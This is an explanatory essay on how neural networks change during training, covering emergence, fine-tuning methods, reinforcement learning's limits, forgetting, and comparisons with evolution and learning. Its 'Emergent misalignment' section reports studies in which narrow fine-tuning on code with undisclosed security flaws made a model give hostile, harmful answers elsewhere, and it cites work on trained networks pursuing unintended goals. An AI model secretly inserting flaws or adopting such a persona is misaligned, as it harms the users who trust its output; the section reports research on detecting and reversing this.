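A sudden improvement in a score doesn't always mean a sudden change in the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that scores with a threshold can create apparent jumps, and recommends checking whether the internal mechanism changed. The product of two four-digit numbers has up to eight digits, and a test usually counts the answer as right only if all of them are. If errors in different digits are independent, steady progress on single digits looks like this:

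| Accuracy per digit | Accuracy on whole eight-digit answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

A score that counts only fully correct answers stays near zero while the network gets much better, then rises fast. It can also fail to show partial learning, as with the transformer that had learned half the digits but got less than 1 per cent of the products right.

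The objection applies more strongly to some of the cases above than to others. Counting retrieval heads requires a threshold for what qualifies, so a gradual change could look sudden if many heads pass the threshold together. Induction heads are better evidence of a sudden change, because the loss and the attention patterns are both continuous measurements and both changed quickly. In grokking, behaviour also changes suddenly, with a sharp fall in the loss on new questions, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the parts of the network responsible had formed smoothly before the fall.

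### Are these discontinuities in Sloman's sense?

Each step of training changes a network's weights only slightly. So if a discontinuity is a difference that small changes of degree can't add up to, training strictly never produces one.

But the networks before and after these changes do differ in the way Sloman had in mind. A table of word pairs covers only the pairs in it, while an induction head can repeat any of the 2.5 billion possible pairs from a 50,000-word vocabulary after seeing that pair once. Sloman described most neural networks as limited to information in changing numerical values, unlike systems that can handle structure. An induction head is built from such values, but it follows a rule with slots for any two words.

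A trained network can contain something very like half of a conditional instruction, which Sloman argued a working program can't. An induction head at a tenth of its strength already makes the right word slightly more likely, so gradient descent can strengthen it gradually. Training can therefore produce some differences in kind through small changes, and an abrupt change in behaviour doesn't show that there were no working designs in between.

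These changes are also much smaller than the step from a reactive design to a deliberative one. Sloman was mainly interested in how a system divides into functions at a large scale, and the transformers already had the layers and attention heads that induction uses. Models with only one layer never formed induction heads during training, because their architecture had no room for the mechanism.

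## Fine-tuning a trained network

AI companies usually train a language model in at least two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the network on a vast collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights, for a shorter time and with a narrower aim, such as answering politely or solving mathematics problems. Both stages usually use gradient descent, so the main difference is the starting point. A few thousand polite answers would teach a network with random weights almost nothing, but a pretrained network has already learned vocabulary and grammar and only has to use them differently.

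### Training on example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write good answers to a set of questions, and training makes each word of those answers more probable. The probabilities multiply, so raising each one can make the whole answer far more likely. If an answer has 20 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, given the words before it, the chance of the model writing the whole answer is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the chance becomes 12 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore lead a model to answers it would almost never have produced by itself, as long as people or a stronger model can supply them.

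Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduces how many numbers must be trained to fine-tune a model. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which training adjusts. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* gives typical sizes of 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs for the original matrix, and 8 for the rank r, which is the width of the thin matrices.

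```
new matrix:          W = W₀ + B·A
whole matrix:        4,096 × 4,096        = 16,777,216 numbers
B and A with r = 8:  8 × (4,096 + 4,096)  =     65,536 numbers
```

That is 256 times fewer numbers to train. *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and found that the method performed as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better on several models. Training fewer numbers this way restricts which changes are possible. Doubling every weight in the matrix, for example, would usually need a rank of 4,096. The restriction hardly matters for many tasks, which suggests that they need only simple changes.

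### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes several answers to a question, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One common version, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the others for the same question:

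```
signal = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

two right out of eight:   +1.73 for each right answer, −0.58 for each wrong one
none right out of eight:  all rewards equal, so no signal
```

The model has to produce a right answer before training can reinforce it. If it succeeds once in five attempts, eight attempts will include a success about 83 per cent of the time. If it succeeds once in 100,000, eight attempts will almost never include one. Two networks with the same architecture and the same training can therefore end up very different if only one of them could occasionally solve the problems at the start.

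### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. A better score on the first attempt fits both views. They therefore often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
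```

Suppose a test has two problems, and fine-tuning makes a model much better at one while it loses the other.

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The fine-tuned model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only half as many problems.

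Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With few attempts, the fine-tuned models did better, but with tens or hundreds, the models they started from caught up and usually overtook them. In one run with a 7-billion-weight model, pass@1 on new problems rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent over 450 training steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. On 30 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, a 7-billion-weight starting model solved 23 at least once. The fine-tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

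Guessing could inflate such results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' working on the hardest problems the models had solved. For most of these problems, each model had produced at least one sound solution. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same overall pattern.

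Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised a 7-billion-weight model's pass@k at every k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that these examples taught the model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stayed within the starting model's limits.

### Longer training and wider search

One reply is that most reinforcement learning runs stop too soon. In ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps and concluded that this had widened the range of problems it could solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that both sides may be right, because training first concentrates on answers that already work, which can narrow the range, and later explores enough to widen it.

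Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several of the ProRL researchers, tested this in *The Invisible Leash?* by tracking individual questions. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but never solved 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Reliability improved greatly on some tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version succeeded on 96 per cent of single attempts, compared with 12 per cent before training, though both models solved every problem when allowed 2,048 attempts. The larger models tested, which had up to 14 billion weights, also stopped solving more questions than they started solving, but by smaller margins.

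Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero. In principle, then, fine-tuning can't make an impossible answer possible. It can only move an answer's probability above or below the threshold at which someone would find it in a realistic number of attempts, so the dispute depends on where researchers set that threshold.

More training steps eventually stopped helping ProRL. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the 3,000-step ProRL model but raised the number of attempts per question from 16 to 512. The average mathematics score rose slightly, from 61.7 to 63.0, after 191 steps. Continuing with 16 attempts raised it only to 62.0 after 535 steps.

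*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the falling pass@k scores. It argues that reinforcement learning mostly trains the model on problems it can already solve. A model that succeeds on one attempt in eight is almost certain to succeed within 256, so further training on that problem can't improve pass@256. But the training does make the model favour fewer kinds of solution, which can leave it unable to solve harder problems. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, its pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. Since there were no right answers to reinforce, training could only make the wrong ones less likely. This required a version of reinforcement learning that, unlike GRPO, still gives a training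 signal when every attempt fails.

They also found that some problems the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. This count is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the starting model may already have been able to solve the seemingly new problems. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time.

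The clearest gains come from tasks where the starting model had almost no success. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) used mazes to test a model that handles images and text. The starting model never solved a maze with two or more turns in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10 per cent of two-turn mazes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256, though some of the new ability came from a teacher. The teacher first helped with problems near or beyond the model's limit, and reinforcement learning then made the new solutions reliable.

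The main comparisons cover fairly small models and short training runs:

| Work | Model size (weights) | Reinforcement learning | Most attempts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | up to 450 steps in their own runs | 1,024 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 to 14 billion | existing models, including ProRL | 16,384 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 3,000 steps, then up to 535 more | mainly average scores |
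| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | 140 steps | 256 |

None of these models is among the strongest of 2026. Larger models may start with more abilities to combine, and longer training on more varied tasks may find more. These experiments can't show how much either would change the result.

### Putting known skills together

A model can have every skill a problem requires and still never combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before reinforcement learning starts, both how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each part separately. If both measures are high, reinforcement learning can make existing solutions more reliable. If the model can do the parts but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to, provided that it sometimes combines them already. If it can't do the parts, it probably needs other training first.

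In Qu's tests on three small language models, some models reliably performed every part of a task but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because no complete solution appeared during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the parts was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. *Select and Improve* (2026) found much the same with chains of algebra problems. After supervised training on two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, it didn't improve performance, even though the model could solve the separate parts.

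Other experiments had more success. Qu describes one in which Yuan and colleagues took models that had learned functions such as f and g separately and used reinforcement learning to teach them to compute f(g(x)). *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could handle more numbers than in training and arrange the calculation in ways they had not seen, though some arrangements remained difficult. But in *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills did not reliably help models combine them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

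These results fit Qu's account fairly well, since a combination that turns up by chance in one experiment may be too rare in another. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports the account with tests on problems of controlled length. Reinforcement learning didn't improve pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, the range that pretraining had covered. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, improved pass@128 on harder problems.

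### How far a model moves and what it forgets

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new task doesn't use. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a language model with 3 billion weights and a robot-control model with 7 billion. They trained dozens of versions. Among those that learned the new task equally well, the ones trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

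The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning works on-policy, meaning that it trains on answers the model itself has just produced. Suppose a question has two right answers, X and Y, and the model gives X 40 per cent of the time, Y 10 per cent and a wrong answer 50 per cent. Keeping only the right answers gives X 80 per cent and Y 20 per cent, so the model still prefers X by four to one. If a supervised example gives Y as the answer, training pushes the model towards Y alone. Both results are perfectly accurate, but they lie at different distances from the start. A standard measure of distance between two sets of probabilities is the KL divergence:

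```
distance = sum of  new × ln(new / old)

X 80%, Y 20%:   0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1)  =  0.69
Y 100%:         1 × ln(1/0.1)                          =  2.30
```

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting, and that the best predictor was the version that swaps the roles of the old and new networks. In a small image-recognition experiment, this version accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 per cent. Behaviour can thus stay mostly intact after a large move in the weights or be disrupted by a small one. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation.

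Supervised training does not have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, the researchers calculated which set of correct answers was closest to the starting network's own, and supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning affected general abilities least, while supervised fine-tuning typically reduced them. But even when a network stays close to its starting point and keeps its abilities on other tasks, reinforcement learning can make it lose alternative solutions on the task it is trained on. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same model and data. On one science and mathematics test, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 55 per cent of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 67 per cent after supervised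 training.

Evolution strategies use rewards in a different way. Instead of sampling different answers from one network, they make many copies of the network, add small random changes to the weights of each, and score every copy on the task. The next network moves in the direction of the changes that scored well:

```
new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change)
```

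Here each score is relative to the average. The method needs only the scores, so it doesn't have to calculate slopes by backpropagation. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of weights, although many researchers had assumed that networks of that size had too many possible directions for it to work. They compared the method with reinforcement learning on the same models and concluded that it was a strong alternative.

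One possible reason for its success is that small changes in many directions improve a pretrained model, so random changes often help. The argument from *RL's Razor* doesn't automatically apply here, because random changes that don't affect the score on the new task can still affect other abilities, and nothing in the formula reverses those changes.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a small, narrow set of examples can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile to people or otherwise harmful, while the original model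 gave no such answers. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions chosen in advance.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so programming examples alone can't explain it. Fine-tuning on the same flawed code also didn't have this effect when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on what the examples implied about the one answering, since someone who secretly gives users dangerous code is acting badly in a way that someone helping with a lesson is not.

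What the model had already learned may explain this. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. Strengthening a general tendency to write like a malicious person may be an easier way to fit the examples than learning a rule that applies only to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found internal activity associated with a "toxic persona" that helped to control the behaviour. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, so it doesn't require extensive changes to the weights.

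Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment, but unevenly across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted internal activity in similar directions for the training examples and the unrelated questions, which may be how the misalignment spreads. The researchers tried different training schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well without the broad misalignment, but found no strong case of one. Such a model may still exist, since they tried only some of the possible ways to reach it.

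### Loss of plasticity

A long series of training runs can also make a network worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, as distinct from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of work that Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, demonstrated it with thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, starting with the weights from the previous task. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear network.

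Part of the problem is that units can stop working. A common type of unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If earlier training leaves a unit with a negative input on every example, its output is always zero, so gradient descent has no slope to follow and can't bring the unit back into use.

The researchers proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but regularly gives a few little-used units new random weights. This restores some of the variety that the network had at the start. In their image-recognition experiments, the method kept the network able to learn.

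*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proposes a network design meant to prevent the loss of plasticity. It gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks, which leave out the step that can silence a unit, can keep learning. But these networks can compute only linear functions, however many layers they have. The proposed design uses pairs of sine and cosine functions to keep some of the advantages of linear networks while still learning more complicated patterns.

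The ImageNet experiments show that two networks with the same architecture can differ in what they can still learn, depending on how each was previously trained. The networks were far smaller than today's language models and went through many more separate tasks than a typical fine-tuning programme includes, so the experiments don't show that a few rounds of fine-tuning seriously harm a language model's ability to learn.

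## Gradient descent compared with evolution and learning

Gradient descent resembles evolution in that it follows local improvements and can't plan ahead. It also resembles learning, because it adjusts one system in response to that system's own errors.

| Route | What changes | Size of a step | What guides it | Condition on intermediates | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | DNA, and through it the rules of development | usually one mutation, with a small or large effect | differences in number of offspring | each must live and breed | variants that spread |
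| Development | active genes, cells, connections | many local changes at once | inherited rules, signals between cells, some experience | the body must stay alive, often in shelter | the adult, until it dies |
| Learning | connections in the brain | from one event to years of practice | errors, rewards, examples, other people | the learner must stay alive | memories, until death or through teaching |
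| Redesign | any part | any size | foresight and tests | none before the product is in use | plans, code and old versions |
| Gradient descent | weights | a slight change to all weights at once | the slope of the loss | a slope to follow | the latest weights, plus any saved copies |

Evolution and gradient descent differ most in how they find improvements. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection acts on them only through the survival and reproduction of the animals that carry them. Backpropagation calculates which way to move every weight before any of them changes. In a network with a million weights, a small random change typically alters the loss by about a thousandth as much as a step of the same length in the direction of steepest descent, because almost all of the random change is perpendicular to that direction.

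Evolution shapes development, which builds a brain that then learns. Researchers disagree about which of these nested processes training matches.

### Evolution, a lifetime of learning, or both

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) compared training with evolution in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Both select systems by their results, and both can produce a system that itself searches for solutions. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who make plans and pursue aims of their own. A trained network might likewise pursue something other than a low loss.

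The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to comparing training with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), an essay on whether AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead. Evolution adjusts a genome once per generation. In between, each brain makes a vast number of adjustments, most of which are lost when the animal dies. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights directly and keeps the result of every step. Pope therefore considered training much closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution.

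But a child doesn't start from random connections. Zador (2019) describes animals as the product of two nested loops, with evolution outside and learning inside. A network that starts from random weights has to acquire in training what an animal gets from both. In *Evolvability* (2009), Valiant similarly suggested that an organism's knowledge consists of what its ancestors learned over billions of years and what it has learned since conception. If so, building a machine with human abilities may require training data that cover both.

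The amounts of data seem to support this. Researchers who ran the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on little text, estimated that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. One could regard the extra text as a substitute for evolution, although evolution can't have given children the content of that text, since nobody wrote anything for almost all of human history and the genome has room for less than a gigabyte. Evolution must have contributed something far more compact, such as a good way of learning from speech.

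An animal gets some knowledge through its genome and some through experience. A pretrained network stores grammar, facts and habits of reasoning in the same weights, and fine-tuning starts from all of them. Pretraining can therefore provide both what an animal would inherit and what it would learn, without separating the two.

*Direct Fit to Nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) describes evolution as a blind fitting process and argues that brains and artificial networks also fit very large numbers of adjustable values to very large numbers of observations. On this account, such systems need not find the simple rules behind the data, because they can do well by interpolating between cases they have already encountered. This is plausible for recognising faces in varied light, but less so for the networks that learned modular addition, because those ended up with a compact rule that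 worked on new questions.

### What development might add

Other researchers think both comparisons leave out development. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes training as a single round of selection. The random starting weights supply the variation, and gradient descent strengthens patterns that reduce the error and weakens the rest. Evolution keeps adding variation to designs that already work, but ordinary training has no such step. When a network later trains only on a new task, gradient descent can change any weight, including those the old task depends on.

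*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) compares machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that joined Darwinian selection to genetics. That theory explains how variants spread through a population but largely leaves out how bodies produce them. According to the paper, machine learning has a similar gap. Gradient descent lowers the average error over many examples, and when examples push a weight in different directions, the result may be a compromise. The procedure doesn't require the network to have separate parts that people could understand or replace.

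Development organises bodies into such parts. Erden and Faltings explain that a growing limb at first contains only the cells that will form bone and the inner layer of skin, and that the other tissues arrange themselves around these cells in response to signals. A mutation that adds a bone therefore doesn't need separate mutations to supply it with muscles, nerves and blood vessels. In fruit flies, one small change to the pathway that controls eye development reused the entire programme for building an eye, making fairly complete eye-like structures grow on the wings.

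Erden and Faltings's criticism of gradient descent is right about growth, since a transformer has the same layers at the end of training as at the start. It is less convincing about structure. Engineers build a transformer by repeating one layer design, and training can form reusable mechanisms within those layers, such as induction heads. Continual backpropagation supplies new variation by resetting some units, and a user can remove a LoRA adapter to recover the old behaviour. Both methods are additions to plain gradient descent, which supports part of the criticism, but they also show that engineers can supply some of what gradient descent lacks without abandoning it.

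Erden and Faltings present two learning systems based on developmental principles and report that these overcome several limits of current methods. Matching large networks at tasks like language is a harder test, because the structure of such tasks is difficult to specify and gradient descent already does well at them.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Through in-context learning, a trained language model can change its behaviour in response to examples in the text it is reading, while its weights stay the same. If a prompt lists four invented words with their English meanings and then uses one in a sentence, the model can translate that word, but it loses this ability once the list is gone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 34 per cent of the time with no examples and 80 per cent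 of the time when the prompt contained some worked examples.

The comparison with evolution has some support, because gradient descent, which changes a network's weights, has produced networks that can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. The clearest evidence comes from small networks. For *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer on many prompts, each built around a different random linear rule, such as "multiply these numbers by these hidden constants and add up the results". Given examples of a new rule, the trained network predicted further answers almost as accurately as the best standard statistical method. Since its weights couldn't have contained the new constants, they must have contained a way of estimating them.

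That way of estimating may resemble gradient descent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how to set the weights of a simple attention layer so that it changes a prediction exactly as one step of gradient descent on the examples would. Small networks they trained on linear problems came close to this solution. The result doesn't show that large language models work the same way.

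Some apparent in-context learning is closer to recognition. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, and models did almost as well on many classification tasks. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to identify a task they could already do.

In-context learning is also a poor match for learning over a lifetime. It is closer to working memory, because what a model picks up from a prompt exists only in its current activity, while a child's lessons change her synapses and can last for decades. Pretraining builds a learner, but it also stores facts, such as the names of capital cities, in the weights. Schooling does the same in a brain, but evolution hardly ever does. Training therefore resembles evolution in the part that produces methods of learning, and lifetime learning in the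 part that stores particular facts.

### When random mutation amounts to gradient descent

Verbal comparisons like these depend on which similarities one counts. In one simple case, mathematics can settle how close two processes are. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a method that improves a network by mutation and selection without calculating any slopes:

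```
propose:  add to each weight a random number with average 0
          and standard deviation σ
accept:   always, if the loss does not rise
          with probability exp(−β × rise in loss), if it does
```

A larger β means stricter selection. Consider a single weight whose slope is g, so that raising the weight raises the loss. The method accepts every downward mutation but rejects a few of the upward ones, and an upward mutation of size ε has about a βgε chance of rejection. Upward and downward mutations are equally common, so the rejections leave a small average movement downhill:

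```
average change per step  =  −(βσ²/2) × g
```

This is the rule for gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

The match holds on average, but a single run can look very different. If β = 10, σ = 0.01 and g = 1, the weight changes by an average of −0.0005 per step, while a typical mutation is 20 times that size. After 400 steps, the downhill movement adds up to 0.2, but random wandering has also moved the weight by about 0.2 in either direction.

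The result holds for any architecture, but it requires mutations small enough that their effects can be predicted from the slope of the loss. Each mutation must be drawn independently from a bell curve, the loss must be a fixed function of the weights, and the average must be over independent runs that start from the same weights. If the method accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss, the average movement is still straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

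Whitelam and colleagues tested this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a deep network with 7,489 adjustable values, the average of 100 mutation runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. With looser selection in a smaller network, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs resembled it. With larger mutations, the networks could still learn but no longer matched gradient descent. Very large mutations stopped them from learning in any reasonable time.

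Averaging over many runs can also hide an important difference between evolution and gradient descent. Gradient descent can't move the two-weight network described earlier away from a = b = 0, but mutations can. About half the runs will end with both weights positive and half with both negative, and all of these networks work. The average of their weights stays at zero, where gradient descent also stays, and a network with those average weights doesn't work.

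Natural evolution matches gradient descent even less closely. The method uses a single network, whereas a species is a population whose members mix their genes. Whitelam and colleagues say that methods with interacting populations, or with mutations that alter a network's connections, don't correspond to simple gradient descent. Animal mutations also act on the brain indirectly, through development. The result shows that selection can follow a slope without calculating it, but not that animals evolve by gradient descent.

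### What selection can find from scores alone

Valiant approached the comparison from the other side, by asking which mechanisms evolution could produce with realistic numbers of animals and generations. In his model, an organism faces n conditions, each present or absent. For every combination of them there is a best response, and together these responses make up a target. A cell's conditions might be the presence of other proteins, for example, and its response might be whether to make one more. An organism's score is

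```
performance = share of situations with the right response
              − share with the wrong one
```

A perfect organism scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

Each generation in the model produces a limited number of variants, and each variant is tested on a limited sample of situations. If any variants beat the present design by a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that does about equally well replaces it. A kind of target is evolvable if this process can get close to every target of that kind from any starting design, with the numbers of variants, tests and generations growing no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while an exponential such as 2^n is about 10^30.

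Evolution in this model never learns which situations went well or badly. Selection responds only to the total score, because a frog's number of offspring carries no note of which flies it missed. Valiant proved that some useful targets are evolvable even so. Suppose a cell should make a protein only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and that all combinations of conditions are equally common. Evolution can start from a cell that always makes it:

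```
response rule                      performance
always                               −0.75
if 4                                  0
if 4 and 1                            0.5
if 4 and 1 and 2                      0.75
if 4 and 1 and 2 and 3                0.875
if 1 and 2 and 3                      1
```

Condition 4 is irrelevant, but requiring it helps at first because the cell then makes the protein less often. Later, dropping the requirement helps. Every step is an improvement, so the lineage has no fitness valley to cross.

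Valiant's guarantee that something is "evolvable" in the model doesn't automatically mean it can feasibly evolve in nature. The proof uses on the order of (n/ε)^6 test situations for each variant, where n is the number of conditions and ε is the acceptable shortfall in performance. With 20 conditions and a shortfall of 0.1, that is about 64 trillion. Evolution might manage with far fewer, since a proof of this kind has to allow for bad luck.

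In 2008, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that Valiant's model is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning, in which the learner chooses rules and receives only the approximate correlation of each rule with the target, without seeing any examples. One half of the proof is simple because an organism's performance is itself a correlation, so a learner with this information can work out which variants would win. For the other half, Feldman showed that survival can supply the same information. He designed mutations so that a variant takes over only if a particular correlation is high enough. The genome then keeps a record of the outcome, and that record influences later mutations.

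*Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows that the equivalence still holds when the target changes slowly, and also when performance must never fall far below its starting level. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) found a large class of evolution procedures that improve steadily if the score reflects how far each response was from the best one. He took this as evidence that evolution in the model is more versatile than people had suspected.

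*Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* notes that the general constructions in these proofs can pass through extremely complicated intermediate organisms, while biology often requires simple circuits. It gives a procedure for targets that depend on only a few of many conditions, in which neither the organism's size nor the number of generations grows with the number of irrelevant conditions. Such results are closer to what a real lineage could do, but they cover fewer targets.

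### Twenty bits and a million wrong guesses

Parity is Valiant's example of a target that evolution can't find. A parity rule triggers a response if an odd number of the conditions in some set are present. With 20 conditions, each one is either in the set or not, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible parity rules.

Any two of these rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, because at least one condition belongs to one rule's set and not to the other's. If the inputs are paired so that the two in each pair differ only in that condition, the rule that includes it changes its answer within each pair and the other rule doesn't, so they agree on one input and disagree on the other.

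A wrong parity rule has a performance of exactly zero. A guess that classifies 19 of the 20 conditions correctly scores no better than one that classifies none correctly, as with Hinton and Nowlan's switches. Trying the rules one by one takes about half a million attempts on average.

Cleverer guesses help only to a limited extent, because the squares of any fixed response rule's correlations with all the parity rules add up to 1. At most 100 parity rules can therefore have a correlation of 0.1 or more in size with a given guess. If a learner is told that its guess has a correlation of zero with the true rule, give or take 0.1, it can exclude at most those 100. In the worst case, it needs more than 10,000 questions for 20 conditions, and about 10^28 for 100 conditions. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that learners who get only statistical answers can't learn parity efficiently, and Valiant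 later concluded that evolution can't find it either.

A learner who sees individual examples can solve the same problem easily. Write 1 for a condition that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and let s1, s2 and so on be 1 for conditions in the hidden set. Each example then gives an equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three conditions:

```
input 110, answer 1:    s1 + s2 = 1
input 011, answer 1:    s2 + s3 = 1
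input 010, answer 0:    s2      = 0

so s1 = 1, s2 = 0, s3 = 1
```

The hidden set contains the first and third conditions. With 20 conditions, the learner needs 20 independent equations. Some random examples repeat what earlier ones already implied, so the learner needs about 21.6 examples on average, and 25 are enough 97 per cent of the time.

This method needs reliable answers. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a batch of 20 equations is entirely correct only about 12 per cent of the time. The learner can try different batches until one gives a solution that fits most of the remaining examples. With 200 conditions, however, a batch would be entirely correct less than once in a billion attempts. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn large parities from noisy answers.

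### Batch size and precision

Gradient descent can fall on either side of this divide. When training averages the slopes over a very large number of examples, only overall correlations remain, as in evolution. For a 20-condition parity, the part of a slope that depends on which rule is correct is typically no more than about 1/1,024 if each example's effect is at most 1. The random variation from a batch of 100 examples is about 0.1, roughly a hundred times larger. Reducing that variation to 1/1,024 takes about a million examples, which is about the number of possible inputs.

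A small batch retains more information about individual examples, provided that the computer doesn't round it away. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how this depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ, which is the smallest difference in a slope that the calculation preserves:

```
b × ρ  < 1/8:                  gradient descent can match any method
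                               that learns from examples
b × ρ² > a logarithmic term:   gradient descent can do no more than
                               a learner with statistical answers
```

With ρ = 1/256, the first condition holds for batches of fewer than 32 examples. The second holds only for batches larger than 65,536 times the logarithmic term. For batch sizes between these limits, the theorems don't determine the answer.

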